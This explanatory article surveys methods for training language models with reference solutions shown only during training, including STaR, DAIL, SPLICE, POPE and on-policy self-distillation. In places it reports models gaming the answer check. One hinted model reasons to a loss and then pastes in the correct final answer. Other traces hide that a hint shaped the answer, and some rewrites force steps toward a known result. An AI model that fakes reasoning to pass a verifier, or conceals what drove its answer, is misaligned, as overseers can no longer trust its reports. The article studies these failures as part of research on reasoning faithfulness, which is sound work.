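# Training language models on privileged reference solutions: traces written with the answer in view, citations of hidden answers, and faithfulness

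## What is a privileged reference solution, and why train with one?

A reference solution is a known correct answer, or a full worked solution, to a problem used to train a language model. Many mathematics datasets include them. The solution is *privileged* when the model has access to it during training but not when answering users' questions. Several families of training methods put the solution into a model's prompt, have the model write or score step-by-step reasoning, and then train the model to reason without the solution. Robert and Qader (2026) review one branch of this work in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and put that branch alone at more than two hundred papers. Nearly everything they cite is a preprint less than six months old, and most of it concerns small models.

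### How a language model learns to reason

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 of them for Qwen3, an open-weight model family common in this research), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. A model will usually write a few steps, called the trace or chain of thought, before it gives the answer, 14. The probability of the whole trace, P(trace | question), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

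The simplest way to improve traces is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect good traces from people or another model, then adjust the weights of the model being trained so that each token in those traces becomes more probable. The model learns quickly because every token provides some signal. But it is trained only to continue correct text. In use it continues its own text, so after a first mistake it is in a situation that its training never covered.

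Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes that drawback by letting the model write its own attempts. A program called the verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the known answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. So even ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reference answer, but it uses that answer only for marking and never shows it to the model.

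Most of the work discussed here builds on one version of this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage. All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, whether they belong to the decisive step or to a stray remark.

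### Why a problem the model never solves teaches it nothing

Suppose the group has eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so training gets a usable signal, with an advantage of about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero. Either way, the eight attempts use computation but produce no update from the reward. Eight right answers also give eight advantages of zero, but this matters much less because the model can already solve the problem.

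An occasional success does not help much. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With eight attempts, that probability is 99% at p = 0.5, under 8% at p = 0.01, and under 1% at p = 0.001. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the lack of mixed groups results from finite sampling. The expected reward may well have a nonzero gradient, but eight attempts will rarely reveal it. At p = 0.001, a developer would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

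Liao and colleagues trained on 64,000 mathematics problems and picked out 4,500 for which no correct trace had ever appeared. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only those problems, with 32 attempts each, plain GRPO barely improved its accuracy on six benchmarks. Performance got worse as training continued, which they attribute to overfitting on the few problems the model could sometimes solve. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 tries. Zhao and colleagues found that more than half of GRPO's batches had no spread in reward within 100 training steps, though that measure does not distinguish groups in which every attempt failed from groups in which every attempt succeeded.

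These are small models, and the share of hopeless problems depends on the model and the dataset, as Ding (2026) points out in *HDPO*. A stronger model would have a different set of hopeless problems, but it would probably still have some, because developers want to train on problems near the edge of what a model can do.

One response is to skip such problems and draw others, which tilts training toward the easy end. The alternative starts from the fact that the solution is often sitting in the dataset already. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, took hard problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, on which their model earned an average reward of 0.091, and put progressively longer opening portions of the solution into the prompt. With the longest, the average reward reached 0.790. The weights had not changed at all. (Nor did the reward reach 1, so even a very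 generous hint leaves some attempts wrong.)

### Teachers, students and KL divergence

A successful attempt written with help can serve as training text. The informed model can also serve as the teacher in a technique called distillation. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the predictions of another model, the student, toward those probabilities. This gives the student far more detail than a single reward at the end of an attempt.

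The teacher is usually a larger model, but when a reference solution is available, the same model can be both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes the solution. Robert and Qader describe such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". On-policy self-distillation uses this setup, with the informed copy scoring the student's own attempts.

To train the student, developers need a measure of how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution T and a student distribution S over the next token v,

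KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

In the earlier calculus problem, suppose a trace has reached "f′(2) =" and, to keep the arithmetic short, has only two possible continuations, "14" and "16". If the teacher, having read the solution, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5, then KL(T ‖ S) = 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the two agreed exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this value.

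KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping teacher and student in this example gives a different value, about 0.51. Minimizing the forward direction, KL(T ‖ S), pushes the student to assign probability to every continuation that is likely under the teacher, whereas the reverse direction, KL(S ‖ T), lets it concentrate on one of them.

### Learning using privileged information

The term "privileged information" predates its use in training language models. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vashist and Vapnik (2009) observed that human teachers offer explanations, comments and comparisons along with their examples, while teachers played no important role in existing machine learning. They proposed giving a learning machine such extra material during training.

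*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) illustrates the idea with biopsies. A program has to classify images as cancerous or not from the pixels alone, because surgeons cannot wait for a pathologist during an operation. Past cases come with a pathologist's written report. The finished program will never receive these reports, but they may still help to build a better program.

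The method Vapnik developed for this, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes of examples. Some training examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the size of each violation is the example's *slack*. An ordinary support vector machine has to estimate a slack for every training example as well as the boundary. Vapnik and Izmailov show that if an all-knowing teacher supplied the slacks, the excess error would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n for n examples, where the usual guarantee is 1/√n. At those rates, a learner would need about 320 examples instead of 100,000.

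No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information, using the pathologist's report to help predict how hard each image is to classify. These estimates are used only during training. Gavrilov's *SVM+* (2012) explains that the finished classifier compares a new image only with training images, although the reports helped to set the weight of each comparison. Robert and Qader draw from the 2009 work the rule that the extra information should help the student learn, but the student should not copy it or use it in the final decision.

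SVM+ follows that rule by construction. The report affects how much a mistake on a given image counts in training, but the label the classifier has to produce, cancer or no cancer, is the same with or without the report. Training on reasoning is different because the target is a text, and the solution shapes that text. A student that learns from traces written with the answer in view can pick up the effects of the answer along with the reasoning, even though its own prompt never contains the answer.

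*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates the *potential* of privileged information, meaning how much better a predictor would do if it always had the information, from its *realization*, the part of that advantage that remains when the information is gone. The jump from 0.091 to 0.790 is evidence of potential, but not yet of realization.

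### What a hint can contain

Privileged information placed in a prompt is a hint, and it need not be the whole solution. For the calculus problem, the common forms would look something like this:

| Form of hint | What the prompt might add |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 14 |
| Worked solution | f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) = 6(2) + 2 = 14 |
| Solution prefix | f′(x) = 6x + 2, with the rest left to the model |
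| Plan | Differentiate the polynomial, then substitute x = 2 |
| Feedback | After an attempt that gave 12: the derivative of 2x is missing |
| Another agent's actions | The calls that a stronger model made to a calculator, without its reasoning |

Methods that rely on GRPO have a reason to prefer partial hints. If a hint reveals so much that all eight attempts succeed, the advantages are zero again. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the model succeeds about half the time, so *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the length of a solution prefix to move the success rate toward a target. Liao and colleagues have the model itself turn the reference solution into a plan that describes only the procedure. They add detail to the plan only when every attempt in a group has failed.

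Feedback suits programming, where running a failed attempt produces an error message that can go into the teacher's prompt. Actions suit models that use tools. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, start from the fact that some companies with very capable models hide the reasoning and reveal only what the model did. They recorded successful runs by a DeepSeek model on customer-service and travel-planning tasks and made three kinds of hint from them. The first lists every tool call with its arguments, such as a look-up of Kevin Lau's user details, and the second keeps only the names of the tools. For the third, the model in training writes its own summary of the run. They also found that less capable models often use such hints poorly until they are trained to use them, so giving a model a hint doesn't guarantee that it will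 be a good teacher.

### Two distributions

Only the teacher's prompt contains the hint, whatever form it takes. When the hint is a full solution, the teacher samples traces from P(trace | question, solution), but the student must sample them from P(trace | question).

A model's distribution over traces can be very different with and without the solution in its prompt. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries without the solution and 80 times in 100 with it. For any trace, the ratio of its probability without the solution to its probability with it shows how much the trace depends on the solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average of this ratio over successful traces written with the solution equals the success rate without the solution divided by the success rate with it, which is 1/80 here.

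Individual traces vary widely around that average. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that |a·b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖. If the hint only suggests looking at ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0 and the model expands and rearranges it itself, the trace is nearly as probable without the hint, and the ratio stays close to 1. If the hint contains the whole chain of inequalities and the model copies it, the ratio is far below 1, even though the verifier gives both traces the same reward. Training on copied traces pushes the student toward text it would almost never have written from the question alone. Some of that text makes sense only next to the solution, such as a substitution that turns out to be exactly right but has no stated motive, or a mention of "the reference solution" when the prompt contains none.

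## How are reasoning traces written with the answer in the prompt?

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the basic procedure. The researchers had large datasets of questions and answers with almost no written reasoning. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, could reason a little if its prompt contained about ten worked examples. STaR uses those examples to have the model write thousands of traces.

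An invented record shows the stages. Its question is "A shop raises the price of a $40 coat by 25%. A week later it takes 20% off the new price. What does the coat cost now?" The dataset gives only the answer, $40.

1. **Attempt.** The model gets the worked examples and the question. It writes: "Up 25% and down 20% is up 5% overall. 5% of 40 is 2, so the coat costs $42."
2. **Check.** A program compares 42 with 40 and rejects the trace. If the attempt had ended in 40, the trace would have gone straight into the training set.
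3. **Hint.** The program asks again, this time with the answer in the prompt. In STaR's multiple-choice experiments the hint was just the word "CORRECT" beside the right option.
4. **Regenerate.** The model writes: "25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to $50. 20% of 50 is 10, so it falls to $40."
5. **Check again.** The answer matches, so the program keeps the trace. If the model had missed even with the hint, the coat question would have dropped out of this round.
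6. **Delete the hint.** The training record pairs the new trace with the bare question, as though the model had needed no help.
7. **Fine-tune.** Developers train on all the kept traces, starting from the original model each time to limit overfitting.
8. **Repeat.** The new model attempts the whole dataset afresh. If it now solves the coat question unaided, its own trace replaces the hinted one.

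Zelikman and colleagues call the hinted second try *rationalization*. Without it, the loop makes no progress on questions the model never answers correctly, and GRPO has much the same problem. As an alternative, they tried sampling with more randomness to get more correct answers, but this made the models worse. More of the correct answers came with bad reasoning, and in the addition task the traces became nonsensical.

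### What rationalization added

The effect of rationalization depended heavily on the task. In multi-digit addition, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. Without rationalization, the model had to get good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to answer CommonsenseQA's five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life without reasoning, and it scored 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger. Rationalized traces covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but they seem to have also helped indirectly, since the share of training questions that the model solved unaided rose from 69.7% to 78.2%.

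On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like the coat question, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it. The run with rationalization also had ten more rounds of training, so even that small gain may not come from rationalization. GPT-J had failed on most of the training questions, yet rationalized traces covered only 0.5% of the training set, because the model seldom wrote a trace that ended in the right number even with that number in its prompt. Current models are far better at this, so the method yields more traces, but the models can also more easily write a plausible path to any answer.

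### The trace as a hidden variable

There is a statistical reason to expect the procedure to work. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the trace as a hidden variable: the dataset records the question x and the answer y, but not the reasoning z that connects them. The probability that a model answers correctly is a sum over every trace it might write:

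P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | z, x)

In the simplest case the last factor is 1 if the trace ends in y and 0 if it doesn't. To make the right answer more probable, training should raise the probability of traces drawn from P(z | x, y), the distribution of traces given both question and answer. For traces that end in y, Bayes' rule gives

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) / P(y | x)

and every other trace gets zero. So the ideal training text consists of the traces that the model would have written anyway, restricted to those that succeed, in their original proportions.

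Suppose that without a hint the model solves the coat problem properly 3 times in 100. Once in 100 it writes "the rise and the cut cancel out, so the coat still costs $40", and in the other 96 cases it gets a wrong answer. The ideal distribution is then three-quarters proper solutions and one-quarter cancellations. Drawing from it directly takes about 25 attempts per success. A model with the answer in its prompt succeeds much sooner, and Zelikman and colleagues suggested that its distribution might be a better place to search for traces. But nothing holds it to the three-to-one ratio. With $40 in view, "they cancel out" is a tempting thing to write, and it might turn up half the time. The hinted model is an approximation to the ideal distribution, and nobody knows in advance how good an approximation it is. (Even the ideal distribution contains the bad trace, because it takes no account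 of anything except the final answer.)

Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between filling in hidden variables and refitting the model. One source of bias is that STaR drops questions for which rationalization fails, which tend to be the hard ones. When they ran STaR on one of Google's PaLM 2 models, it ended up with valid traces for only 80% of the GSM8K training questions. Their method, TRICE, keeps one trace per question in memory and replaces it whenever an unaided attempt succeeds, so a hinted trace is only a starting point. TRICE ended up with valid traces for 99% of the training questions and reached 74.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR.

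That result did not come from the hint. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues filled the memory with unaided traces, because starting from traces written with the answer in the prompt had made training slower and its results worse. A simpler method, which sampled four unaided traces per question and kept the correct ones, did even better, at 77.9%. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, its own correct traces may well be better training text than hinted ones. Hints are most useful for problems the model never solves unaided.

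### Why a correct final answer proves little

The proper solution and the cancellation both end in $40, so the verifier accepts both. But a student that learns the cancellation will still answer $40 if the coat's price rises by 50% and then falls by 40%, when the correct answer is $36.

Without a hint, the check does filter out some bad reasoning, but it works less well when a model can easily reach the right answer by accident. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five. The appendix to *STaR* collects flawed traces that passed the check, including one about where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree (d)." The check is more reliable for arithmetic, because a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong result. Phan and colleagues likewise found right answers with bad reasoning much less often on GSM8K than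 on multiple-choice tasks.

A hint removes most of this protection, because the model already has the string that the verifier checks for. In the crudest example, Phan and colleagues also trained the hinted model that proposed the traces, in a version of the method they later abandoned. The model learned to imitate the unhinted model until the last line and then paste in the reference answer. In a problem about renovating a house for profit, its trace calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct final answer, 70,000. In one run, the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted models averaged about 0.61 up to the start of the final answer and about 42.5 from there on. The traces passed the check even though the answer had almost no influence on the reasoning.

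It is more worrying when the answer influences the reasoning a little at every step. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined traces from multiple-choice questions that didn't mention that a hint had affected the answer. The experimenters added longer and longer openings of these traces to a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The rate at which it chose the hinted answer usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change, so a reader who looks for one false step in such a trace may not find any. The hint affected which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

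### Reverse generation from question and answer

In STaR, the model is given the correct answer and asked to justify it only after failing to reach it unaided. In *reverse chain-of-thought generation*, the model skips the unaided attempt and writes every trace from a question and its known answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use this method because they have plenty of expert-checked answers but few derivations.

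The answer can be a long piece of writing. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and paired each with a response that Qwen3-Max had improved over several rounds. They gave each pair to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and asked it for the reasoning that would lead from the query to the response. The student model trains on that reasoning with only the query in its prompt.

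This procedure has no verifier like the one in STaR. A program can't mark an open-ended response as right or wrong, and checking the response would be pointless anyway because the developers set it before the model wrote any reasoning. The quality of the data depends on the trace, which the basic procedure doesn't check.

### Rewriting an expert's solution

When the prompt gives only the final answer, the model has to work out all the reasoning itself, and on hard problems it often can't. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested this with 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed every problem in 32 attempts each. Training it on STaR's rationalizations made it worse at other hard problems.

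Training the model on human solutions to the same problems had the same effect. People who write solutions leave out steps that a reader can supply. One geometry solution in the dataset relies on an angle being acute without proving it. A model that learns to write this way also learns to skip steps that it needs.

Mendes and colleagues propose an alternative, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), in which a frozen copy of the model reads the expert solution and rewrites it in full in the model's own style. The student then trains to produce this expanded version from the problem alone. For an ordinary chat model, a careful prompt was enough to get usable rewrites. Qwen3 models with long reasoning traces kept referring to the solution even when instructed not to, and corrected themselves less often.

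For those models, two copies of the model generate the trace together. One copy sees only the problem and proposes each token. The other also sees the solution. It accepts the proposed token if it gives that token at least a set probability, and otherwise substitutes one of its own. On the coat problem, the first copy might begin "Up 25% and down 20% is up", and the second would then reject "5%". The resulting trace stays close to what the student would write on its own but reaches the expert's answer.

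Some of the rewrites contain a forced step. In one example the model derived a result with an irrational part and simply ignored that part, because the known answer didn't have one. DAIL tries to discourage the student from learning such steps by adding a bad example to the training objective. Besides the teacher T, which has the full solution, there is a copy N that has only a list of the solution's intermediate results. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next without deriving anything. At each token of the rewritten trace, training reduces

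KL(S ‖ T) − γ · KL(S ‖ N)

where S is the student and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The student moves toward the teacher's predictions and away from those that the list of results would encourage.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten traces raised scores on the training problems but lowered them on new ones, as expected if the model had been learning shortcuts. On new problems, DAIL improved *pass@128*, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right, by up to 31%. Mendes and colleagues emphasize repeated attempts because a single attempt at their hardest problems succeeds only about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore mostly in what the model can find over many attempts, and is weaker evidence of how often its first attempt is right.

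### Splicing hints into a running trace

A model can also write most of the reasoning without seeing the solution. SPLICE, a workflow described in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), uses three models. The *demonstrator*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, works on a problem without the reference solution. The *tutor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has the solution and monitors the demonstrator's work. The *student*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, is used only once the traces are ready.

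The tutor first breaks the reference solution into steps. When the demonstrator finishes an attempt, the tutor marks which steps it got right. If the attempt fails, the program cuts the trace back to the last useful paragraph, adds a hint and lets the demonstrator continue. Hints have five levels, from naming the next goal to carrying out the one step where the demonstrator is stuck. The level rises when the demonstrator stalls and falls when it makes progress.

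The tutor also rewrites each hint to sound like the demonstrator. In the coat problem, the program might delete everything after the opening line and insert, "I should check which price the 20% applies to." The demonstrator continues from there as if it had written the hint itself. Reasoning models often ignore text inserted into their traces, so for the next 200 tokens the program stops the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "Wait" and "Actually".

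Mahdavi and colleagues ran this on 2,500 contest problems and accepted 2,130 traces, of which 1,362 contained at least one hint. The student trains on each accepted trace in full, including any hints, with only the problem in its prompt. After 121 defective traces were removed, students scored 64.4% on recent AIME papers, compared with 60.6% for students trained on the demonstrator's unedited traces. On olympiad proofs, 41 of 1,440 attempts earned at least 6 out of 7 points, up from 20.

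The tutor is a stronger model than either of the others, so it's hard to know how much of this to credit to the reference solutions. Students trained on traces with the inserted hints did produce similar hints to themselves in 30.5% of their proof attempts, with no tutor present, while students trained on unhinted traces never did. It is unclear whether these passages help. Mahdavi and colleagues did not run the obvious test of leaving the hint tokens out of the training loss.

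### Hinted attempts inside reinforcement learning

All of these methods prepare a fixed set of traces and then train on it. Hints can also come in during reinforcement learning.

Ding's method, HDPO, is close to STaR's hinted retry. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the same model tries again with the reference solution in its prompt. HDPO keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, then trains the model, given only the problem, to match the predictions it made on those attempts when it had the solution. Ding proves that keeping only correct attempts gives exactly the distribution that an idealized form of reinforcement learning would aim for if it started from the hinted model, but users will get the model without the hint.

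On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one strong setting of HDPO raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 82.3% to 84.0%, but lowered first-attempt accuracy from 65.2% to 63.0%. A gentler setting avoided nearly all of that loss but gained less, and Ding notes that the small gains varied with the hardware.

Privileged On-Policy Exploration, or POPE (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), leaves the hint in the prompt. For each hard problem, the hint is the shortest opening of a human solution, among several tested, that leads to at least one success. Half of the training prompts contain the problem, this opening and an instruction to continue from it, while the rest contain only the problem. GRPO rewards what the model writes after the prompt, so the model is never trained to imitate the human text.

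In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models increasing shares of a solution and found that openings barely raised accuracy until most of the solution was visible. Showing a random selection of its words helped more steadily. Short openings may still be enough for POPE, which needs only an occasional success rather than high average accuracy. When no opening works, POPE uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

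*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes NuRL, which also adds hints during reinforcement learning, but only when the model can't solve a problem unaided. The model writes the hints itself, and abstract, high-level hints work best. For the coat, a suitable hint might be "a percentage always applies to the current price". The reward depends only on the final answer, so, as with any answer check, flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer is still rewarded.

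The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who sees the hint | Text trained on | Prompt it is paired with |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | The model, after a failed attempt | Its hinted trace, if the answer is right | Question only |
| Reverse generation | The model that writes the traces, every time | The whole trace | Question only |
| DAIL | A frozen copy of the model | The expanded expert solution | Question only |
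| SPLICE | A separate tutor | The demonstrator's trace with the hints in it | Question only |
| HDPO | The model, after a whole group fails | Its correct hinted attempts | Question only |
| POPE | The model, in half of the prompts | Its own attempts, without the solution opening | The prompt that produced each attempt |
| NuRL | The model, on problems it can't solve unaided | Its own attempts | Question plus hint, where it used one |

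### Deleting the hint or leaving it in

Deleting the hint trains the model on the task it will be given later, but it pairs each attempt written with the hint with a prompt that lacks it. Keeping the hint avoids this mismatch, but the model then trains on easier problems than it will be given later and may come to depend on the hint.

Zelikman and colleagues observed this dependence early on. In some experiments, they left hints in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't forget how to rationalize. The model learned that the hinted option was always right. Asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport and then answered "train station", the option marked correct.

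Qu and colleagues think POPE avoids the problem because reasoning models go back over their work. A model given the opening of a solution often restates or rechecks it, and so practices on situations it could plausibly reach alone. To solve the problem without the opening, it then only has to reach one of those situations, because it has already learned to finish from there. When they instructed the model to continue without restating anything, it did better on problems with the opening and worse on the same problems without it, as this explanation predicts. With the normal instruction, POPE raised first-attempt accuracy on recent contest problems from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

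*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* reports consistent gains from NuRL over strong baselines, but when Mendes and colleagues tried NuRL on their 417 AIME problems, it did worse than GRPO without hints. They attribute this to the model learning to rely on hints. That is plausible because the model had failed each problem 32 times before training, so it would have needed hints almost constantly and had little practice without them.

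## How does a model teach itself with the solution in view?

POPE and NuRL leave a hint in the prompt while the model writes, so the model may come to depend on it. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, the student writes its attempt from the question alone, and a copy of the model that has the solution then scores the attempt token by token. The student never trains on text written with the solution in view, but the solution still affects every training target.

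### The algorithm

For each problem, the student writes one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its input is the teacher's prompt followed by the student's attempt, as if the teacher had written the attempt itself.

For the calculus problem, the teacher's prompt repeats the question, gives the worked derivation under the words "Here is a reference solution", and ends with an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem "using your own approach". Although the teacher never writes anything, Zhao and colleagues included this instruction so that the student's attempt would be a natural continuation of the prompt. The teacher's predictions are then those of a model solving the problem afresh after reading the solution.

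A model has to generate new text one token at a time, but it can compute its predictions for every position of an existing text in a single pass. Robert and Qader put the result at two tables of roughly 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities, one for the teacher and one for the student. With T and S for their predictions at position n, and N positions in the attempt, the loss is

Loss = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_v min( T_n(v) · log( T_n(v) / S_n(v) ), τ )

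The inner sum is the KL divergence at one position, except that the minimum with τ limits how much any single token v can add.

Training changes only the student's weights. If it also changed the teacher's, it could easily close the gap between the two by making the teacher ignore the solution.

STaR discards traces that end in the wrong answer, but OPSD trains on every attempt. OPSD couldn't filter attempts by their answers, since most reach the 1,024-token limit before giving one.

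### The update at one position

Suppose the student is working on the coat problem and has written "25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to $50. 20% of". To keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has three tokens: "50", "40" and "the".

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the KL | Student minus teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.785 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
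| 40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.161 | +0.40 | 0.33 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.069 | +0.10 | 0.18 |

The contributions add up to a KL divergence of 0.55. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to each token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the logit for "50" goes up by an amount proportional to 0.5, and the logits for "40" and "the" go down. The last column shows the student after one step of size 1 taken directly on the logits, which reduces the divergence to 0.22. Real training instead changes the model's weights, which produce the logits, and takes much smaller steps.

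The update at this position is the same whichever token the student drew. But if it drew "40", every later position continues from a mistake, and the teacher has to predict what comes after "20% of 40", where knowing the solution may not help much. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) measured something close to this by giving the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem. The gap between teacher and student was small while the failed attempt matched the successful one, jumped at the first token where they differed, and faded within about twenty tokens.

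### Why the loss needs a cap

The teacher and student differ mostly in style. Zhao and colleagues used keyword lists to identify stylistic tokens, such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore", and mathematical tokens, such as "denominator" and "equation". Across ten problems, the mean KL divergence for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 0.85 at stylistic tokens and 0.14 at mathematical tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.06.

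Part of this gap comes from the setup. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student because this pairing gave the largest divergence on mathematical tokens. It also gave the largest on stylistic tokens.

A single stylistic token can outweigh a real mathematical correction. If the teacher gives "Okay" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, that entry contributes 0.9 · log(90), or about 4.05, more than seven times the whole divergence in the coat example. Capping each entry at 1 would reduce this one to 1 and leave the coat example unchanged. A capped entry also stops contributing to the gradient, because the gradient of a constant is zero. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training without the cap was unstable and performance collapsed.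 They didn't tune the cap, and it limits any large entry, whether the token is a filler word or the decisive number.

### Forward and reverse KL

OPSD uses the forward direction, KL(T ‖ S). To see why the direction matters, suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.49 to starting the coat problem with "25% of 40", 0.49 to multiplying by 1.25, and 0.02 to a mistaken start. One student might put 0.98 on the first method and 0.01 on each of the others, while another might give all three the same probability.

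| Student | Forward KL(T ‖ S) | Reverse KL(S ‖ T) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrates on one method | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spreads evenly | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is far lower for the even student, although that student makes the mistaken start a third of the time. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the concentrated student, which has almost stopped using one valid method. Robert and Qader cite an earlier comparison on translation, summarization and arithmetic that found the same trade-off. Reverse KL gave the best performance and the least diversity, and forward KL did the opposite.

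The first version of OPSD used a compromise, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares teacher and student with the average of the two. Zhao and colleagues later tested all three and found that forward KL gave the strongest gains. The direction only affects training at positions the student reaches, so if the student never begins with the second method, it gets no practice at finishing it.

(The names are not consistent across papers. Li and colleagues use the same formula as Zhao and colleagues, KL(T ‖ S), and call it "reverse".)

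Reverse KL can be minimized with reinforcement learning. Instead of comparing all 150,000 probabilities, a developer can use log(T/S) for the token the student drew as that token's advantage. In the coat example, the advantage is +0.98 if the student drew "50" and −1.61 if it drew "40". Averaged over the student's probabilities, it is −0.65, which is minus the reverse KL divergence. This version needs less memory but gives less information per position. In the first version of *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the success rate within eight attempts on the 2025 AIME was 84.1% when comparing the full vocabulary and 82.1% when using only drawn tokens. Li and colleagues found that using only drawn tokens was unstable in their runs.

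### Feedback and demonstrations as hints

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposed a closely related method within days of OPSD. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), doesn't need a dataset of solutions. The student writes a group of attempts at each problem, as in GRPO. If any attempt succeeds, the teacher's prompt includes it as a correct solution. If none does, the prompt includes the feedback the failed attempt produced, such as a division-by-zero error and the input that caused it.

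In one of their examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that line in the prompt, the model's predictions change sharply at only a few tokens of the original code and barely change elsewhere. The feedback contains no corrected program, so the model has to work out where the mistake is.

SDPO starts with the reverse KL divergence, KL(S ‖ T), so its gradient has the same form as GRPO's but with a different advantage for each token. Hübotter and colleagues found training more stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and with a teacher updated slowly toward the student instead of kept frozen. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 48.8% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

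On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was right or wrong, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but the gap varied widely. After five hours of training on chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached 80.0% with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO. On biology, GRPO did better with both models tested.

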